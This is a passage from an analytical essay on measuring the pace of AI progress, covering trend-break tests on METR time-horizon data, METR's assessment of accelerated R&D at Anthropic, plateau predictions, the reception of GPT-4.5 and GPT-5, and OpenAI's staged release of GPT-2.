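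The sup-Wald test corrects for this. It calculates the test statistic at every possible break date, keeps the largest value, and compares it with the largest value that a series without a break would typically produce. In the simplest case, where only one number can change, this raises the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate from 3.8 to about 8.7.

A forum commenter ran a sup-Wald test on METR's data, using code written by Gemini 3 Flash. The test found a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, where the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five. It found no later break in the data available at the time. The p-value was about 0.03, meaning that a series without a break would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time. That figure is approximate because the test's thresholds assume a long series, and METR had only about fifteen record-setting models.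 The break date also falls between Epoch's two estimates, which is more reassuring than the p-value.

A sup-Wald test can't show much about the newest release, even though people most want an answer just after a surprising launch. Analysts usually don't look for breaks in the first and last 15% or so of the series, because a line fitted to two or three points can have almost any slope.

Epoch AI used a different safeguard for one of its eight curves, a line with a possible break. It chose between a single straight line and a line with a break using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for every extra number it needs. A break needs two extra numbers, the date and the new slope. For a series of 20 models, a break therefore has to reduce the sum of squared residuals by about a quarter to be included.

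Epoch's two trend lines have to meet at the break, so together they can represent a change of pace but not a jump. If the real change was a jump, it will appear as a steeper slope. Epoch's reasoning split allows for both, so it is better suited to telling them apart.

The best protection is to choose the break date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the introduction of a new training method. Otherwise, an analyst can publish the result for each of several dates, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

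### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure a change of pace from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate shifted many forecasts in November 2026.

METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. But Anthropic could decline requests,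 and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers both released and unreleased models. From October 2025, these scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years at the earlier rate.

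Other reasonable analyses gave accelerations ranging from 1.1 times, which is almost none, to 2.9 times. This range matters at least as much as the interval, which covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method. METR's starting point of October 2025 also falls just before Opus 4.5, which raises the usual concern that the date was chosen after the fact. Overall, METR allowed for more uncertainty than the interval does and considered both 1.3 and 3 times plausible.

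When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make its later growth look faster than it was and 1.9 an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the industry-wide figure less trustworthy.

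METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems hadn't yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI sped them up by as much as 12 times, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought.

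Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

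The 1.9 figure therefore deserves weight as a measurement that outsiders can partly check, and the 80% figure deserves weight as the opinion of people who saw more than they could publish. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the July models were low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day.

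### A jump at Mythos and a steeper line

Part of the rise in METR's chart could also be a one-off jump. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. This version leaves out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a one-off jump at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models rule this out because they keep moving away from the old trend line. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. An earlier Anthropic document estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and adding the unreleased models and other recent ones raised the estimate to 1.9.

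The two interpretations are hard to tell apart. METR's new line rises by 29 points a year, so the old pace was about 15. A slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one would be about 25 points a year. The gap between the two forecasts therefore grows by only about four points a year, while Epoch's interval for a single leading model in 2026 extends about three points on either side. It could take a year or more of new models to tell which interpretation is right.

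A one-off jump would explain the large gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards. METR's statement about training compute makes it harder to attribute such a jump to Anthropic simply training a much larger model. But dprkay points out that METR may have ruled out only faster *growth* in compute as the cause of the steeper slope, which would leave a one-off increase in compute possible.

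Timing is a problem for the idea that Mythos itself caused the steeper slope. If Mythos sped up Anthropic's research, the effect should appear some months later, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model well and the models they build with its help take time to train. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. An immediate change of slope makes more sense if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5.

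dprkay also tried leaving out the Mythos models altogether. The remaining models were improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. Both can't continue for long, since the weaker models would overtake the stronger ones. They may be catching up by learning from Mythos, in which case their recent pace is temporary. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic's pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. He or she also accepts that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match what people expected.

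### Whether the faster pace is new, and whether it can last

Another possibility is that Anthropic's pace really did change, but OpenAI had made the same change a year earlier. A comment in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) makes this argument in response to METR's report. The ECI frontier roughly doubled its pace in 2024, but that speed-up came from OpenAI's models and didn't appear in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier hasn't sped up twice. On this view, METR may have measured the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

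The frontier can appear to accelerate when a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined annual growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, though neither company had necessarily changed its pace.

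Epoch AI's public scores fit this explanation fairly well. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Epoch logged six successive records, from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, a pace of about 17 points a year. The pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) was about 18 points a year. This comparison is rough, stops four months before METR's assessment, and leaves out the internal models, but it shows no doubling of the industry's pace in the first half of 2026.

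METR's estimate of AI's role is the main reason to think something new has happened since. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what that estimate would imply. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If each had contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Improving efficiency takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and only the work speeds up, then

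speed-up of efficiency gains = √(speed-up of researchers' work)

so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, and they do so sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times by now.

This figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff polls, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, because the figure depends heavily on how much experiments limit progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would require about a 40-fold speed-up, ten times what its staff then reported. If that was right, even a 12-fold speed-up would be far too small to double the pace, and most of the acceleration must have another cause.

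Cotra's calculation also implies that a faster pace lasts only if AI help keeps growing. If AI help stopped improving, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would gradually bring the pace back down. Later models would then follow a line parallel to the old one but higher, so a temporary speed-up would end up looking like a jump. For the pace to keep rising, AI help would have to grow faster still.

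According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. dprkay lists several possible bottlenecks. Reinforcement learning probably already takes up too much of training compute for its share to double again. By mid-August, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most were consuming about $7,500 of output a day at list prices, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's actual cost is a tenth of that, it could afford only a few more doublings.

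### The prediction of a plateau

Some researchers read the same kind of chart as evidence of an approaching slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They used the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

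Their simplest version fits one S-curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues found that the curve had already passed this point, on 6 June 2025.

That date implies a low ceiling. It falls between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, with 138 minutes, and the fitted curve passes close to most of the data, so its ceiling must be between about three and four and a half hours. Seven weeks before the paper came out, METR had already published a longer horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from January, opens with that figure.

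The paper's main model is more plausible. It separates what a model can do without reasoning at length from what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Base ability and reasoning ability both depend on a model's release date, and reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training. When the researchers modelled each as an S-curve, the inflection point was in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning ability. On this account, the arrival of reasoning kept the overall trend going while base models were levelling off. Reasoning would soon level off too, and progress would then depend on another breakthrough of similar size.

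Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error. Taking square roots gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 5 minutes |
| S-curves for base and reasoning ability | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential curve | 18 minutes |
| Flexible curves (splines) for base and reasoning ability | 23 minutes |
| Exponential curves for base and reasoning ability | 54 minutes |

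The researchers mostly acknowledge that these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. All the errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. The curves were also fitted to minimise different kinds of error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest few models, and only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise exactly that error.

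The paper also proves a theorem about capability as a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing once the last one has. On a logarithmic chart, its line can only get flatter, but METR's line got steeper in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this steepening because reasoning switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

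METR objects to fitting S-curves before growth has slowed, because small differences in the data can then "yield wildly different asymptotes," or ceilings. The formula shows why. Far below the ceiling, it is approximately

h ≈ γ × e^(δ₁d + δ₂)

so the data determine γ × e^δ₂ but not γ itself. If the doubling time is 131 days, a ceiling ten times higher with an inflection point 14 months later would fit the early data almost equally well.

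This objection is decisive if growth hasn't begun to slow. Ge and colleagues thought it had, and they had some reason to. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 204 days, much slower than in the year before. But this slowdown involved only a few models and lasted only a few months, until Opus 4.5 ended it. In the invented example, it takes far more data than this to detect even a halving of the pace.

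Later measurements are strong evidence against a plateau on METR's tasks. The researchers' main model and METR's exponential curve gave similar forecasts until July 2026, but AI models passed both curves well before then. At METR's long-run pace, the longest time horizon on the new tasks would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about eight hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR estimated that model's horizon at 16 hours or more. In the S-curve model, reasoning ability could at most double after June 2026, which left room for roughly one more doubling of the horizon. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

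These results don't rule out the more general idea that progress comes from a series of methods that each reach a limit. A new method may have replaced reasoning as the source of growth, or reasoning may have had more room to improve than the curve implied. But without a predicted date or ceiling, the idea is compatible with almost any data. It became testable only when Ge and colleagues predicted dates, which now look too early.

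The better evidence for a slowdown is now the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's results on its own internal work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes. But the growth figures cover only the four months from June to October, which is too short a period to distinguish a slower pace from ordinary scatter, as was also true of the slow stretch in 2025.

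## Releases taken as signs that progress had stalled

Claims that rapid AI progress has ended are almost as old as ChatGPT. In 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the technology had "reached a plateau", according to Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*. Four later episodes provided better evidence for such claims: a run of press reports in late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4, and GPT-5. Each involved a real disappointment, but it could have reflected a slowdown across the frontier or only a problem with one company or method.

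### The scaling wall of late 2024

The first episode concerned unreleased models. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest models in development were disappointing the companies building them. Bloomberg's story, which NDTV carried, covered three companies. OpenAI had finished the first round of training on a very large model called Orion, which did badly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have been, given its size and cost.

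Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was an early advocate of ever larger training runs.

Three companies had run into similar trouble at once, which was evidence about the method and not just about one company's mistakes. But companies already had another method. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September, and Hu and Tong described it at length, along with similar work at Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Their article supported the conclusion that companies were changing how they improved models, which is a much weaker claim than saying that improvement was ending. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* took roughly this view the same week and warned that the reports were easy to misread. OpenAI's chief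 executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall", but this was weak evidence because his company depended on continued progress.

Nobody could check the reports against METR's time horizons, which weren't published until March 2025. The speed-up that Epoch AI later identified had already begun when the reports appeared. The following year's scores were also evidence against a stall. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Epoch AI lists 49% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

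### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025. It was the company's biggest model to date, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes that it had no training in reasoning. It didn't advance the frontier, and many people saw it as a failure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company.

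Whether GPT-4.5 was below trend depends on which trend it is compared with. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compared its benchmark scores with those expected from its pretraining compute. To estimate how much scores rise with compute, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes. Meta had released them within eight months, so differences in their scores mostly reflect compute rather than better methods. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it did at least as well as the estimate predicted.

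So larger pretraining runs were still producing gains of about the usual size. GPT-4.5 looked weak because reasoning training was producing bigger gains for less money, and the best models had improved. This is a little hard to reconcile with reports that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets. Perhaps OpenAI had expected more than past scaling justified, or coding improved less than performance on the benchmarks tmychow used.

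GPT-4.5, released in February, was evidence about only one method, pretraining without reasoning. Seven weeks later, in April, OpenAI released o3, whose 94-minute time horizon was about 60% longer than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone who had concluded in February that progress was over would have had to change their mind.

Meta released its first Llama 4 models in the same month as o3 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Behemoth's training compute at more than three times GPT-4's, yet it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. Most of those, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less compute. Llama 4 was some further evidence against relying on pretraining alone. Otherwise it was evidence only about Meta, because a weak model from a company that isn't in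 the lead doesn't change how capable the best models are.

### What people expected of GPT-5

GPT-5 was different because OpenAI was a leading company, and both GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been obvious leaps over the models before them. Many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the GPT-5 name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 in turn, but had decided that none of them was good enough. At the launch, Altman called GPT-5 "a significant step along our path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model with high accuracy* (2025).

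Altman had also described the model much more modestly in February 2025, six months before its release. In a roadmap that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, he said GPT-5 would be a system that combined much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3, and would reason at length when a task called for it. Anyone who remembered this had good reason to doubt that GPT-5 came from another enormous training run. Few people seem to have remembered it, and OpenAI's promotion of the model didn't help.

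The names also made earlier progress harder to see. Wildeford thinks o1 should have been called GPT-5, since it was the closest thing to a change of paradigm. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* suggests the same of o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024. If OpenAI had given either model that name, the August 2025 model would have been a decimal update, and probably nobody would have judged the whole field by it, even though its position on the trend line would have been the same.

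### A mixed set of results

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares it with o3 on dozens of tests, including these:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 64.8% | 62.6% |
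| Tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| FActScore (factual errors, so lower is better) | 23.5% | 2.8% |

A reader could build either story from this table. The fall in factual errors is large, and the gain on science questions is tiny.

GPT-5's results were less impressive when compared with those of its competitors. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 problems because they didn't run reliably on its systems, and GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all of them. Wildeford reports that GPT-5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 when Epoch ran the test independently. GPT-5 also scored lower than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

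The launch went badly. ChatGPT used a router to choose a version of GPT-5 for each question, and many users didn't know which one they had. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison, explained that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. One independent ranking placed the model first at its highest reasoning setting and below GPT-4.1 at its lowest. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models without warning, and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. Many of the first week's complaints were therefore about a weaker model than the one METR tested, or about the loss of a familiar one.

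Within two weeks of GPT-5's release, the New Yorker, New Scientist and the Financial Times had published articles suggesting that progress was slowing. *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw et al., 2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, who called GPT-5 the "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling and said that it hadn't worked. Stuart Russell of Berkeley compared the mood to the collapse of the AI boom in the 1980s. Officials in Washington soon repeated the idea that progress was slowing.

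Some of the article's evidence was about business. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whose team had found GPT-5 mid-tier across a range of tasks but fast and cheap, pointed out that AI companies were sending engineers to help customers install their products. Kapoor argued that they wouldn't bother if they expected to automate all human work soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, replied that a company can sell products and pursue AGI at the same time, and that profits make the research easier to pay for. On this view, companies are about equally likely to send engineers whether or not they expect to automate all work soon, so the practice shouldn't change a forecast much.

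The best single piece of evidence about the trend, METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, was available on launch day. The estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, a new record. The next day, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had described the model as "somewhat above-trend". Its writer had first called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release", but then decided this was too hasty. Wildeford had forecast 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The result was a third of a doubling below this central forecast, well within ordinary scatter.

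### Why o3 and GPT-4 gave opposite impressions

Someone who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a small improvement, and someone who compared it with GPT-4 saw an enormous one. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. Adding the time between releases makes the comparisons agree:

| Comparison | Time between releases | Horizon longer by | Implied doubling time |
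|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36 times | About 200 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25 times | About 190 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Under 4 months | 1.5 times | About 204 days |

All three are close to METR's long-run figure of 196 days, and the differences between them are far too small to be meaningful. Obsolete took the smaller multiple for GPT-5 as a possible sign of a relative slowdown, but GPT-5 also followed GPT-4 after an interval five months shorter than the previous one. Per month, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was at least as large as the previous step.

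Progress seemed to have stalled because people compared the gains between models released less than four months apart with the gains between models released almost three years apart. They made this mistake because companies had begun to release models so quickly. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and Epoch's count, the lead changed 17 times, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median stay at the top as about seven weeks. At the long-run pace, the time horizon grows by less than a fifth in seven weeks, so a new leader usually looks only slightly better than the last.

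When GPT-4 came out, by contrast, most people's idea of AI was ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, an improved version of technology from 2020, so they saw almost three years of progress in a few months.

Old benchmarks also misled people because they left newer models less room to improve. The New Scientist article said that the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were smaller on many benchmarks than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked which ones, the article's writer named two, including HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. Only 33 points remained after GPT-4, so no later model could have matched its 67-point gain. Obsolete reports that on SWE-bench Verified, which was still hard, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 2.8% and GPT-5 scored 65%.

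GPT-5 was below the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025. At the 109-day doubling time METR estimated for models since 2024 on its old tasks, the step from o3 to GPT-5 would have been a full doubling. Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 ruled out the very rapid gains some people had expected from reinforcement learning after o3's preview, and Greenblatt lowered his forecast partly for this reason. This was a reasonable conclusion to draw from GPT-5, but a much weaker one than the one in the headlines.

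### The hundredfold increase that didn't happen

Many critics treated GPT-5 as a test of whether much larger training runs still worked. Heikkilä and colleagues cited estimates that OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of thousands of new chips, compared with several thousand older ones for GPT-4. If OpenAI had used all those chips for one training run, such a small improvement would have been alarming.

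Progress almost certainly hadn't stalled when GPT-5 was released. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said in launch week that pretraining compute had grown roughly a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but not from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT to use less than its immediate predecessor.

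Epoch's explanation is that new reasoning methods made post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, far more productive. Until 2024, companies typically used about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. A company would therefore have reason to put its effort into post-training, where budgets were still small, before scaling up pretraining.

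OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments at a time when Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. Altman also cited a shortage of chips, which would have kept OpenAI from serving another giant model to everyone who wanted to use it.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Sceptics can reply that the lack of a giant model is itself evidence of diminishing returns, if a modest improvement on o3 was the best OpenAI could do with more than two years and billions of dollars. OpenAI had good reason to want a much larger and better model. It had trained Orion, which Epoch thinks was probably an attempt at GPT-5, and then released it under a lesser name. Google, Anthropic and Meta had also been disappointed by their own large models. OpenAI's spending on research compute was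 on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport gives another reason to expect a stall. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but companies could no longer build better cars and were tuning the ones they had. Post-training raises scores on particular tasks without the broad gains of a new generation, so its improvements should run out sooner.

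Some evidence from how people used the models supported this. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies calling the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, though they thought the tools had made them faster.

The claim about pretraining held up, at least for that period, and the companies' own reports, Sutskever's remarks and OpenAI's choices all support it. Pretraining still worked, but it had become a worse investment than the alternative. tmychow's analysis suggests that the tenfold increase in scale for GPT-4.5 improved the model about as much as earlier increases had.

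OpenAI also hadn't yet tried the next full step in scale. Orion used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but a true successor by the old pattern would have used a hundred times as much. Wildeford calculated that OpenAI wouldn't have enough chips for that until about the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the billions it spent had not gone into one disappointing model.

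The argument fails because diminishing returns to one input will slow progress only if nothing replaces that input. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still landed on the long-run trend, so something had already replaced the missing compute.

By one estimate, companies were multiplying the compute for reasoning training by ten every four months, and Epoch thought they couldn't keep this up for much more than a year. So in August 2025 it was reasonable to predict a slowdown in 2026, but not to say that one had already happened.

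### The year after GPT-5

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did little to settle whether progress had stalled. In November 2025 METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement. The same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of almost five hours. By early January Willison (2026) was describing GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as an inflection point for programming. He wrote that the models had improved only incrementally, but enough to make many harder coding problems solvable, which suggests that what people do with AI can change without a leap in scores.

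Forecasters had expected fast progress, but slightly less than METR went on to measure. In about September 2025, the odds in a small prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, implied a median of a little under 12 hours and about a 30% chance of 16 hours or more. METR estimated that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least 4.5 times the horizon of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Both figures use METR's enlarged task collection, on which GPT-5 scored higher than in METR's original estimate.

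The outcome most strongly contradicted the people who had announced a plateau, but it also contradicted some who had been more careful. Wildeford had written that GPT-5 "weighs strongly against" very fast scaling. That inference held for 2025 but was too strong for 2026, and Greenblatt had to reverse a similar one by the spring.

Newport's point about breadth has held up better than his forecast, which underestimated how far post-training could improve models. The largest gains since GPT-5 have been in programming and other work that a computer can check, where we would expect post-training to help most.

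## Releases taken as sudden leaps, and one leap that was missed

Some releases have caused far more alarm or excitement than their place on the trend line justified. ChatGPT astonished the public in 2022, although it was hardly more capable than models OpenAI had been selling for most of a year. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, best marks a real change in the pace of progress, but it drew much less public attention.

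### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

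OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Many researchers objected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that publicity protects people from fakes better than secrecy does. In Zhang's view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that photos can be doctored. Zhang also thought the text was too flawed to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story, newly discovered unicorns have one horn in the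 first sentence and four in the second. Zhang later added a correction, having looked at the wrong page of unselected samples, and said that the real ones were much closer to OpenAI's chosen examples. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied in OpenAI's defence, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

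OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had more evidence. OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

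OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and the researchers saw no code or campaigns. The researchers thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May.

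This doesn't show that the fears were baseless, because OpenAI gathered the evidence while withholding the full model and couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. But the half-size version, which was almost as convincing, had been public since August, and other groups had already built similar models.

Five years later, Jack Clark, one of the people behind the announcement, judged it more harshly in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models, much later, and with less serious effects than the team had expected. The most disruptive use so far had been producing low-grade text for money, which wasn't on the list. Clark also suspected that withholding the model had encouraged others to copy it.

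Clark explains that the team looked at GPT-2 and foresaw all the successors that scaling could produce. Their forecast of the trend was excellent, but they mistakenly treated the danger of those successors as a property of GPT-2, whose time horizon METR later estimated at two seconds.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020, was one of the successors the team had in mind. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper appeared "to no fanfare" and that many researchers scoffed at using so much computing power for moderate gains on benchmarks.

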